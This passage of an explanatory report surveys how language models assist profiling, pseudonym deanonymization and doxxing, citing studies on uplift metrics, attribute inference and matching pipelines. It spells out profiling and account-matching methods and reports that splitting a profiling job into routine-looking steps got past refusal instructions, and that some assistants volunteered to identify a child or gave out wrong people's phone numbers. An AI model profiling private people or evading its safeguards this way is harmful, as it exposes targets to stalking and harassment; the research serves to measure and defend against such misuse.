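# How language models help people compile personal data, deceive targets and misuse legal procedures

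## What uplift means and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that learn to read and write from huge collections of text. When linked to a search engine or an email account, they can also look things up and act on what they find. Most people who ask for such help mean no harm, but stalkers, fraudsters and people who want to harass someone through the courts can ask for it too. Uplift usually means how much a model improves such a person's success, speed or cost compared with the best tools available without it.

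Suppose a tenant asks a model to research a prospective landlord. The model searches for the name and city, discards results about other people with the same name, opens a property register, a company record and old complaints from renters, and writes a page of notes. A stalker who knows a woman's name and employer can ask for the same thing. His search also starts from a name and a place and combines information from scattered pages. Only the results differ, with the tenant reading about deposits and the stalker about a street, a gym and a weekly running club.

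The three families of misuse are profiling, social engineering and abuse of process. Profiling means compiling a set of facts and inferences about one person. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, access or money. Abuse of process means using a lawsuit or an official complaint for a purpose it was not made for, such as wearing an opponent down. An early paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), warned of models that correctly infer private facts and of personalised scams at scale. Its four headings for malicious use were disinformation, fraud and manipulation, attack code, and surveillance and censorship; misuse of the courts was not among them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts automated profiling and social engineering in a single category because it argues that a model's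 reasoning and autonomy lower the barrier to entry for both.

### Two ways to state the gain

People who work on uplift do not agree on what it means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting with an explicit risk model and basing the measure on it. Such a model specifies who the attacker is, what tools they already have and what would count as success.

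With those settled, there are two quantities to compute. Let p₀ be the probability that an attempt succeeds with the best tools short of the model, and p₁ the probability with the model. The uplift in success is the difference:

Δ = p₁ − p₀

Now let c₀ and c₁ be the cost of one attempt, in money or in hours. On average a success costs c/p, because the attacker pays for the failures as well. The uplift in cost is the ratio:

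R = (c₀/p₀) ÷ (c₁/p₁)

A model can barely change the success rate while greatly reducing the cost of each success. In an invented example, a fraudster pays an investigator $300 per person to find out where people work, and the investigator succeeds 60 percent of the time. A model does the same job for $3.10 per person and succeeds 62 percent of the time. An experiment would need roughly nine thousand attempts in each group to detect that two-point difference reliably. But the cost per success falls from $500 to $5, so $3,000 buys about six hundred answers instead of six.

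Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make much the same distinction in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They separate "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. After testing Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, they concluded that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives an economic reason to care about throughput. Attackers can usually raise their odds of success by spending more on each target, but the spending reduces their net gain, so they benefit from more success per unit of cost.

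Neither measure is enough alone. If a novice could never have done the task without the model, p₀ is zero and the ratio can't be used, but the difference still can. Ratios also mislead when p₀ is low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a gain of some 12 percentage points and a ratio of about three and a half. The confidence interval around the 4.16 is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and is higher than the ratio of accuracies. These figures all describe the same result, in which novices with models still got most answers wrong.

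### Agents, reasoning effort and error rates

Models that answer only from memory are poor at investigation. Most of the relevant studies use agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as web search. The agent writes a query, reads the short extracts that come back, chooses which pages to open, reads them, and updates its notes. It then looks for gaps in the notes and writes the next query. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent of this kind to measure how exposed people are. After each round, their agent can add a fact, replace an outdated one or delete one that new evidence contradicts, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds. A person with a search engine does the same work, but the agent can do it unattended.

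Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much intermediate text a model generates before it answers. More effort costs more and takes longer, but the model can then compare several candidates, detect inconsistent dates, and reject a plausible but wrong answer.

Precision and recall are the two standard measures of how accurately a system identifies people. Suppose ten people write under pseudonyms, and all ten could in principle be identified. A system names five of them, four correctly, and gives no answer for the rest. Its precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, is four out of five, or 80 percent. Its recall, the share of identifiable people it correctly identifies, is four out of ten, or 40 percent. If its operator sets it to name people only when a match is nearly certain, it may name just two, both correctly, which raises precision to 100 percent and lowers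 recall to 20 percent.

Precision also depends on which writers are included. If ten more are added whom nobody could identify from the available records, and the system assigns wrong names to two of them, recall stays at 40 percent but precision drops from 80 percent to 57 percent, or four correct out of seven. Each error attaches the wrong person's name to someone's words, and a stalker or an angry crowd may act on it.

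*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning effort helps a model match professional profiles to pseudonymous accounts. At 99 percent precision, high effort found 45 percent of the people and low effort found 36 percent, but at 90 percent precision the two did about equally well. In a harder task, matching people by their comments on films, high effort helped at every precision level, but recall stayed low. At 90 percent precision, it was 8.5 percent with high effort and 5.2 percent with low effort.

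### What each kind of study can show about a novice

The most direct test of uplift is a randomized trial with novices in the attacker's role. Some work with language models and others with the internet alone, and researchers compare their results on the same task. The most developed examples come from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modeled on making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

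These numbers are too small to show that the models gave no uplift. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large loss as well as a large gain. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so a trial that records only whether participants finish can miss help along the way.

The 57 novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who worked on screen rather than at a lab bench, gained a good deal more. This study is probably the closer parallel for the misuse discussed here, since searching, writing messages and drafting complaints are also done on screen. But models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. A trial on people therefore measures their skill with the model as well as the model's ability, and an agent that needs little steering could help a novice more than such a trial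 suggests.

Results vary widely across this literature. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists, among others, a study of 15 randomized teams that found no significant difference, one that found a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4, and the study by Zhang and colleagues that reported 4.16. Some of the variation comes from study design. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that model refusals can lower participants' results, while access to several models can raise them because participants use one to check another. The term "novice" also covers different levels of skill. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which timed 62 Meta employees on hacking challenges, the 31 non-experts all knew how to use a Linux terminal. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to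 name the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period in every claim, and to treat any broader claim as unproven.

Other trials measure how targets respond. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested deceptive emails on 101 recipients, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had 36 volunteers chat for a week with both a human and a model, without knowing that one was a model. Such trials show how well a model's messages work on real people, but not whether a novice could have set up the attack, because the "attackers" are skilled researchers.

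Comparing a model with experts tests whether it can replace skill that a novice would otherwise have to hire. In Chen and colleagues' study, human experts spent about 18 minutes on each target and made no errors. The two most accurate versions of the AI agent they were compared with found several times as many facts and got 92 or 93 percent of them right, at a cost the researchers estimated at less than $3 a target. A model that matches an expert helps an attacker who could never hire one far more than an attacker who already employs one. But security researchers built the agent in this study, and a novice using an ordinary chatbot would not necessarily get the same results.

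Older algorithms are the weakest baseline for measuring uplift. Lermen and colleagues adapted a technique that had once linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. At 99 percent precision, it identified 0.1 percent of the people, while the language model identified 45 percent. This is good evidence that automation can now handle messy, free-form text, which the older technique handled badly. But a stalker's real alternative is his own patience and a search engine, so the comparison doesn't show a 450-fold uplift for him. Lermen and colleagues say a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues, and that models mainly reduce the cost of using them.

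Simulating victims is the cheapest method. One model plays the scammer and another the target, so researchers can run thousands of conversations without deceiving anybody. This is useful for comparing models or tactics. However, *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) acknowledges that real people have emotions and background knowledge, and do things outside the chat, such as telephoning a relative. The success rate against simulated victims is therefore not an estimate of how many people would pay.

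### Marginal risk and the fall in cost

Stalking, fraud and vexatious lawsuits all existed before language models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the concern should be marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology such as web search, or beyond other models. They were writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, but their argument applies to other models too. A model adds little by repeating information that is already on Wikipedia, and a fraudulent email it writes poses no new danger if a spam filter would stop that email whoever wrote it.

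Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps: identify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defenses, show evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defenses could meet that risk, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven misuse studies against it and found six incomplete. The study on spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one recipient) covered neither existing defenses nor evidence of added risk. The researchers noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

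The argument is sound, but people often stretch it into a weaker one, that a model adds nothing if a skilled person could already do the same thing. Rodriguez and colleagues' "cost collapse argument" counters this claim. Expense, time and expertise have always limited complex attacks to a few people, so a tool that removes these barriers removes a protection, even if every step was possible before. Making attacks easier is therefore a marginal risk in itself. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for this. One of their examples of an inadequate defense is that AI-generated child abuse material may overwhelm the police, which is an argument about volume.

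But saving time or money helps an attacker only if a shortage of either was the obstacle, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues look for the bottleneck in each type of attack before testing a model on it. A fraudster with thousands of targets gains a lot when the time or money needed for each one falls a hundredfold. A stalker has one target and may have plenty of time, so the model's uplift for him depends on whether it finds something he could not have found himself. Someone who floods a court with complaints saves on drafting but pays the same filing fee as before.

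Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. AI companies rely on marginal risk when they decide whether to release a model, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that they use inconsistent baselines. Some comparisons are with the world before modern AI, others with the riskiest models already on the market. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes company policies that permit weaker safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The companies reason that this hardly changes the total risk. GovAI doubts that a company can judge a rival's model accurately enough to know this, and warns that small increases can accumulate unnoticed. Ten releases that each add 10 percent to the risk left by the one before would multiply it by about 2.6, even though each comparison with the previous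 model would show an increase of only 10 percent.

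## Compiling a profile of a named person

Suppose a stranger wants to learn about Joan Tipton, an invented engineer at a water company in Leeds, and knows only her name and employer. Chen and colleagues gave their agent the name and employer of each target, and the agent's procedure shows how a model builds a profile from those two facts.

Opening every link the agent's searches return would be slow and costly, so the model first scores the short extract that comes with each link. It scores the extract for relevance, new information and signs that the full page holds more. It then opens only the pages that score well.

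Next the model checks which of those pages are about the right person. Another Joan Tipton teaches in Ohio, and a third is an engineer in Hull. The model compares each page with the original name and employer, and with the facts it has collected since, and discards the page if the match looks weak. Checking against the original details stops an ambiguous page from redirecting the search to somebody else. But if the model wrongly accepts one page about the Hull engineer, it adds her old school and home town to its notes, and the next page about her looks like a better match than it should.

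The model extracts the passages about Tipton from the accepted pages, along with links and photographs. A model that can read images transcribes any writing in the background of a photograph and looks for clues to the location. The agent then reconciles the new facts with the old. If a 2021 staff list has Tipton in York and a 2025 conference programme lists her in Leeds, the agent replaces the older entry. At the end of each round, the model searches all its notes for conclusions that no single page supports, and for gaps. If the notes mention a degree but no university, for example, the next queries are for the university.

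### Three tiers of information

Chen and colleagues sort the agent's findings by how much reasoning each one requires. The first tier consists of identifiers that appear explicitly on a page, such as Tipton's full name, her work email address and a link to her professional profile. A keyword search finds these without a language model.

The second tier consists of facts that one source implies but does not state. Tipton's running club publishes her account of a marathon she ran a week after her twins started reception, the first year of English primary school. She never gives their age, but children start reception at four.

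Facts in the third tier do not appear in any single source. According to the water company's website, Tipton inspects a treatment works outside the city on Thursdays. The running club lists a Thursday evening session near the works, and its attendance records include her name. Anyone who reads all three pages can work out where she is every Thursday until about eight o'clock.

One volunteer in the study had a profile much like this. The agent went from the volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies, where no single post was sensitive. Location tags clustered around cafés near a workplace in one city, weekend posts came from a second city, and reviews of expensive restaurants came from both. The agent used these details to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of disposable income, and the volunteer confirmed all three.

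### Inferring what a text does not state

The second tier depends on attribute inference, which means deducing unstated facts about a person, such as location or age, from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad measurement of how well language models do this. In one example, a commuter complains of always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne because drivers there make that unusual manoeuvre.

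For the main test, the researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes. They asked nine models to infer the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5 percent of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 percent) and place of birth (92.7 percent), less accurate on current location (86.2 percent), and least accurate on income (62.5 percent). The researchers estimated that using a model costs about a hundredth as much as using human labellers and takes one 240th of the time.

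The 85 percent figure measures how often the model agreed with a careful human labeller, who could also see the forum names and, for the hardest cases, search the web. Nobody asked the Reddit users themselves whether the labels were right. The labellers could assign only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible attributes, or about 28 percent, even though they had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The models were tested only on labels of which the labellers were at least fairly certain, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can work out 85 percent of the facts about any Reddit user. It is still an impressive result for a system that saw only the comments.

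GPT-4 is now an old model, and capability matters on this task. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 51 percent and the largest 66 percent. But a newer model can't score much higher than GPT-4 on this test, because answers that correct a labeller's mistake are marked wrong. The most comparable figures for later models come from Chen and colleagues, who ran their agent on four models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 80 to 95 percent of the agent's facts about location were right, as were 59 to 90 percent of its facts about basic identity (name, age, sex and ethnicity). That agent had web access and a named target, so its scores neither confirm nor contradict the Reddit result.

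A target who has written little in public may still reveal personal details in conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that poses as a friendly companion while steering the conversation towards where the user lives, their age and their sex. In 224 conversations with simulated users who were instructed not to reveal these facts, the chatbot guessed 59 percent of the facts correctly. Real people may be warier or much more talkative than the simulated users.

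### Accuracy, time and cost of a full profile

Chen and colleagues give their main result as over 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3, but the three numbers do not all come from the same run. The targets in the main experiment were 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, all first authors at a computer science conference. The agent ran on several models, and the study compared it with three human experts, who were doctoral students in computer science.

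| | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 min | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 min | 30% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 min | 3% |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 min | – |

The cost estimate is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took longer than the students. GPT-4o was fast and accurate, but it refused nearly a third of the time.

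Two annotators checked every fact against its source, removed duplicates and discarded vague entries. They both labelled the same roughly 30 percent of the sample and agreed on more than 95 percent of that portion. These checks measure precision well but not recall, because nobody compiled an independent list of the facts available to find.

The agent was no better than the students at finding web pages, using 12 to 14 per person while they used about 15. But it got six or seven facts from each page, and the students got about one. Some of that difference may reflect how much the students bothered to write down. Many of the agent's facts were harmless, since the largest categories were accomplishments and online presence, which for an academic means papers, prizes and a homepage. The agent found almost nothing about health or money, the two subjects that people in a separate survey rated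 most sensitive.

In a second experiment, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations judged their own profiles. With GPT-4.1, the agent found 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of them. With the academics, the same model's accuracy was only 79 percent overall and was lowest on personality and values, at 21 percent. The volunteers may have accepted flattering descriptions of their own character more readily than the annotators, who wanted documentary evidence. But the volunteers also knew the truth about their homes and families, which the annotators could only check against the web.

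Ordinary chatbots did much worse than the purpose-built agent. Without web access, models got almost nothing right, so the facts came from searching, not memory. ChatGPT with search and reasoning found nine facts per person, fewer than the students did, with 92 percent accuracy. In this study, then, a chatbot mostly saved time and effort for someone who could use one but could not build an agent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and more capable models need less engineering around them.

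### Why public facts can harm when combined

One objection is that all of this information was already public. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, recalls that American cities once gave every home a book listing nearly everyone's phone number and address, and that people considered this normal. Data brokers have long sold compiled records about individuals. If Tipton's employer, club and children's school year are all on the open web, a model that reads them exposes nothing she had kept private.

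This argument is strong for the first tier, because a search engine returns the same email address. It fails for the third, because nobody ever published where Tipton spends her Thursdays. Combining individually harmless facts can reveal something sensitive, which is known as the mosaic effect. The result is new information even though none of the facts are new.

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to object to a profile even when it reveals nothing new. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Tipton's club publishes attendance records so that runners can follow each other's training. When a stranger uses the same records to learn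 her movements, the recipient and the purpose have changed.

Chinese universities publish articles about prizewinners with their names, courses and photographs, and few people read them. A student complained on the platform Xiaohongshu that searching for a name and a region was enough to bring these articles up. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, and Chen and colleagues found that the commenters' most common demand was for consent.

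People disagree about when profiling invades privacy. Chen and colleagues asked 60 other people, most of them men and familiar with language models, to rate how invasive a stranger's discoveries were in six situations. They rated combined facts as more invasive than facts inferred from one source. But answers to whether systematic profiling from public data invades privacy at all ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The tenant in the first section, who checks on a landlord, is one reason to hesitate before calling all such profiling invasive.

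Sometimes an assistant offers to identify a person before any user asks. For *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, Harrison Dupré (2026) interviewed a mother in Utah who had posted a video of herself and a young daughter singing in a car, without naming the child. Below the video, Meta's built-in assistant suggested asking who the passenger was. When the mother tapped the suggestion, the assistant named the girl and her sister, and a later suggestion produced their ages. It appears to have drawn on years of posts by relatives, including a grandmother's picture of one of the girls as a newborn. The account relies on the mother's own description and screenshots. If it is accurate, the assistant used a post meant to tell family about a birth to identify a child in someone else's video.

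Assistants on platforms other than Meta's also do this. When Chen and colleagues gave the assistants on major social platforms only usernames, most produced fairly complete profiles, but those on WeChat and Reddit did not. The researchers reported the problem to the other platforms, and only Feishu, a Chinese workplace platform, indicated that it planned to act.

### Wrong-person errors

A profile of 96 facts that is 93 percent accurate contains about seven errors, and a profile of 101 facts that is 79 percent accurate contains about 21. The reader can't easily tell which facts are wrong, and a wrong one may be true of someone else. Meta AI's research mode was the least accurate of the systems in the study that could search the web. It returned 18 facts per person, and fewer than 1 percent of them were correct.

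Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused. ChatGPT found an old number and a former address in a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles, so a stalker using that answer would have called the wrong person.

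Errors can also affect people nobody was searching for. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish man who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from customers of businesses he had no connection to. Google's Gemini had supplied his number in most of the cases where the source was known, and ChatGPT in one. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, one customer sent him details of a medical treatment with her name and photograph, so the error exposed her as well.

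The cause is unclear. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing. One researcher suggested that a company had once used the line and that its old web pages had entered the training data. Another thought the models might have invented the number, since they do not produce digits at random and can favour certain sequences. Google also raised this possibility. The remedy depends on the cause, since deleting old web pages would not stop a model from producing a number it had made up.

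### Ready-made doxxing tools

Doxxing means collecting and publishing someone's personal details, usually to expose them to harassment. *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (Antipov, August 2026) describes an investigation by the research group Open Measures into AI tools built for doxxing. On a far-right imageboard whose members coordinate harassment, the group found discussion of at least three such tools from October 2025 onwards. It also found finished reports on at least four private individuals. Mentions of the tools had spread to another harassment forum and a Discord channel.

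The developers connected existing models to search interfaces and databases of leaked records rather than training their own. A user could type in a name and get back email addresses, accounts and approximate locations. One tool could search for many people at once. Another appeared in March 2026, and its creator said it could produce a complete dossier from a single request.

That is a developer's boast, and no one has published an accuracy test. It is also hard to say how much the language model adds. Chen and colleagues' agent used only public pages, whereas these tools start from stolen data, and anyone with the same databases could look a person up by hand. With the model, users don't need to know where to look or how to fit the results together, which saves a lot of work for a forum that picks target after target.

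Antipov reports that forum members warned that the models mix up different people or invent details. These errors may not discourage them much, because a crowd that wants someone to harass can act on a wrong address. The person who lives there may then face threats or a false emergency call that brings armed police to the door.

### Tests of countermeasures

The easiest defence is to have the model refuse. When Staab and colleagues submitted their inference requests in 2023, models from OpenAI and Meta refused none, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent and Google's refused 10.7 percent. Many of Google's refusals were for comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered an unrelated filter.

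Chen and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They gave four models a standing instruction not to help identify or profile private individuals, then ran each model through four stages of the agent's work. The instruction stopped 6.9 percent of attempts in GPT-4o's reasoning stage and none in the other 15 combinations of model and stage. The researchers attribute this to how the agent splits the job into requests that each look like routine document processing, without openly requesting a profile in any of them. Google's own research product, which received the whole request at once, refused every time. The researchers recommend filters that detect the pattern across many steps, but they did not test one.

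Targets can try to protect themselves by adding false facts to their own web pages, or instructions for a model to ignore the contents. Neither method worked more than 0.23 percent of the time. Removing names and places from one's writing helps more, but not enough. After Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymizer, GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55 percent accuracy, down from about 86 percent, because dialect and local habits remained in the text. Anonymized text can also reveal who wrote it, a separate problem known as re-identification.

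The remaining option is to publish less. Universities, employers and clubs could use initials where a full name is unnecessary, avoid linking a person's accounts to each other, and remove hidden data from files. Of 49 images that the agent collected in one run, seven still contained details such as the camera model, creator or location. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much any of these steps would reduce what the agent finds. They helped some volunteers file erasure requests, using the agent's report to show where the information was. The publishers took down the original pages and the copies. All the volunteers had said beforehand that the information was out of their control.

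## Matching pseudonymous accounts to people

Erasing the pages that contain a person's name does not erase what that person writes under a pseudonym. Suppose Joan Tipton, the invented engineer in Leeds, also posts on a technology forum as "Sluicegate", where she complains about her managers and once described her treatment for depression. She has never given her name, but over four years she has mentioned pumping stations, Yorkshire, twins and marathon training.

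None of those details is rare, but the combination can be. If one user in 100 lives near Leeds, one in 50 works in water treatment and one in 20 runs marathons, and the three are unrelated, a forum with 89,000 users should have about one person who fits all three. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed the same effect with official records. According to Lermen and colleagues, she found that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex is unique for 87 percent of the US population.

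Tipton was protected mainly by the work needed to identify her, since somebody would have had to read thousands of strangers' posts and compare each one with her professional profile. Researchers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that the clues are public but using them takes so much work that hardly anyone tries. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have ended this protection, and they tested the claim on pools of up to 89,000 accounts.

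### The Netflix Prize attack

Before language models, automatic matching worked only on data already organized in tables. In 2006 Netflix published more than 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could single out 99 percent of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

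Their algorithm scores every record against what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best record only if its lead over the runner-up is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match. This threshold matters because Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the right one was often missing. To test the threshold, the researchers deleted the target's record and reran the search, and the algorithm usually reported correctly that there was no match.

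The 99 percent figure comes from simulated attackers, whose knowledge the researchers sampled from the records themselves. They tested only a few dozen real people, all users of the film site IMDb, and matched two. Both matches were very strong, scoring 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. One match exposed ratings from which the researchers could guess a man's politics and religious views, which he had not revealed on IMDb.

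The method requires both sources to list the same films with scores and dates. Forum posts aren't structured this way, so pseudonymous accounts remained largely safe from it. Only targets important enough to justify a skilled investigator faced much risk of being identified.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents that could run code and were given plain-language instructions. In pools of 1,000 subscribers, with only two ratings known, an agent using GPT-5 found 79 percent of the targets and one using Claude 4.5 found 53 percent. The original algorithm found 56 to 60 percent, depending on how much error in the dates it tolerated. With eight ratings known, all of them found more than 97 percent. On tabular data, then, the models help an attacker mainly by removing the need to design an algorithm.

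Ko and colleagues also tested a case with no table to match against. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without names. The researchers picked 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. For ten of them, the agent found a name that public evidence supported. Because the researchers chose promising histories from about 1.6 million, this result does not give a success rate for search logs in general.

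### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages. Suppose a stalker has Tipton's professional profile and wants to find her forum account.

In the first stage, extraction, a model reads everything each forum user has posted and writes a short biographical summary, such as "engineer, north of England, two children, runs long distances". This is attribute inference applied to a whole forum. The model also writes a similar summary of Tipton's professional profile, so that it can be compared with the forum summaries.

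The search stage converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Comparing embeddings takes little computation, so a computer can quickly search the whole forum and return the 100 summaries nearest to Tipton's. Sluicegate's might rank 14th, behind those of several other engineers who run.

In the reasoning stage, a cheap model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely account, or none. A more capable model then compares that account with Tipton's profile. The comparison can show that the forum user changed jobs in the same year as Tipton, or that a promising candidate graduated a decade too early. Using the more expensive model on only one pair per target keeps the cost down.

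The model attaches a confidence score to each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of interview transcripts, found that models' own confidence labels work as a filter that takes almost no extra effort, though some models' labels are much more reliable than others'.

An attacker with thousands of targets can instead calibrate by having a model compare proposed matches two at a time and choose the more plausible one. After many rounds, the results produce a ranking. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar knockout tournament to find texts by the same author among tens of thousands. This kind of calibration requires many proposed matches, so it is no use to a stalker with one target.

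### Three datasets with known answers

Nobody can check a guess about who owns a truly anonymous account without exposing the owner. Lermen and colleagues therefore built their tests from accounts whose owners they already knew, or from single accounts that they split in two.

For the first dataset, the researchers found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their pages on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts but left details such as employers, cities and hobbies. The task was to find the account that matched each LinkedIn profile among about 89,000 accounts.

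The second dataset consists of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in 2024 in both the site's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each user's two sets of comments as if they came from different people, and kept only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. The evidence was deliberately thin, as nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places.

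For the third, they split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later account, and removed a year of comments in between so that shared news events would not reveal which accounts matched. They then searched for matches to 5,000 of the earlier accounts among 10,000 later ones, half of which were decoys from other users.

The table shows recall, the share of people each method found, at two levels of precision. The older method is adapted from the Netflix attack.

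| Test | People sought | Candidate accounts | Older method, 99% precision | Models, 99% precision | Models, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit, earlier to later | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

On Hacker News, embedding search alone reached 4.4 percent recall at 99 percent precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised recall to 45.1 percent. Embeddings are good at shortlisting the right account but poor at ranking it first. With the divided Reddit histories, the true match ranked first about 60 percent of the time and in the top 15 about 80 percent of the time. A high similarity score was also a poor indicator that a match was correct.

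The reasoning stage increases recall tenfold only at the strictest threshold, 99 percent precision. There it correctly identifies 445 of 987 people (45.1 percent), which allows at most four wrong answers. Embedding search identifies 43 (4.4 percent), too few to allow even one wrong answer. The gain is still large at lower thresholds. The reasoning stage triples recall at 98 percent precision, from 16.1 to 50.0 percent, and doubles it at 90 percent precision.

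High reasoning effort helped at 99 percent precision but not at 90, largely because of how the test was designed. The effort setting applied only to the model that checks the final pair, and that model can reject a proposed account but cannot suggest a better one. More effort therefore only helps it separate correct matches from incorrect ones, which matters little to an attacker who tolerates one error in ten.

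Even the gain at 99 percent precision is uncertain. When Lermen and colleagues varied the number of candidates, recall at that precision was only 33.0 percent with all 89,000. That run also appears to have used high effort, yet its recall was lower than the 36.0 percent reached with low effort in the main test. At this threshold, one or two more or fewer errors can shift recall by many points. The film test, with ten times as many people, is firmer evidence that effort helps. In that test, higher effort raised recall at 99 percent precision from 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

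### Pool size and how much a person has posted

A bigger forum makes the search harder, but only slowly. At 90 percent precision, the full method found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 Hacker News accounts, 63.2 percent among 10,000 and 55.2 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these and smaller pools:

recall (in percent) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

N is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase lowers the result by about nine percentage points. The line gives 45 percent for a million accounts and 27 percent for 100 million. Embedding search alone drops faster, from 47.6 percent among 1,000 accounts to 26.6 percent among 89,000, and its line reaches zero before ten million accounts.

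The researchers never tested a pool larger than 89,000, so the figure for 100 million extends the line to a pool roughly a thousand times larger than any in the data. A forum of that size would also include many more people who closely resemble any given user. A similar line for the divided Reddit histories gives about 35 percent at a million, and the researchers advise reading that estimate with large margins of error.

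What a person has written affects matching more than the number of candidates does. In the film test, at 90 percent precision, the method found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, 8.4 percent of those with two to four, 23.2 percent of those with five to nine, and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more. These figures reflect how much a user's writing in the two places overlapped, not how much they wrote. Someone who posts every day about chess on one account and gardening on another gives a matcher little to compare, while Tipton's few remarks about pumps and marathons correspond closely to her public profile.

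### From an account to a name on the open web

A stalker who knows Tipton's name looks for her account, but members of a harassment forum more often start with an account and try to find out who owns it. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent a summary of a pseudonymous account and let it search the web for the owner, without a list of candidates.

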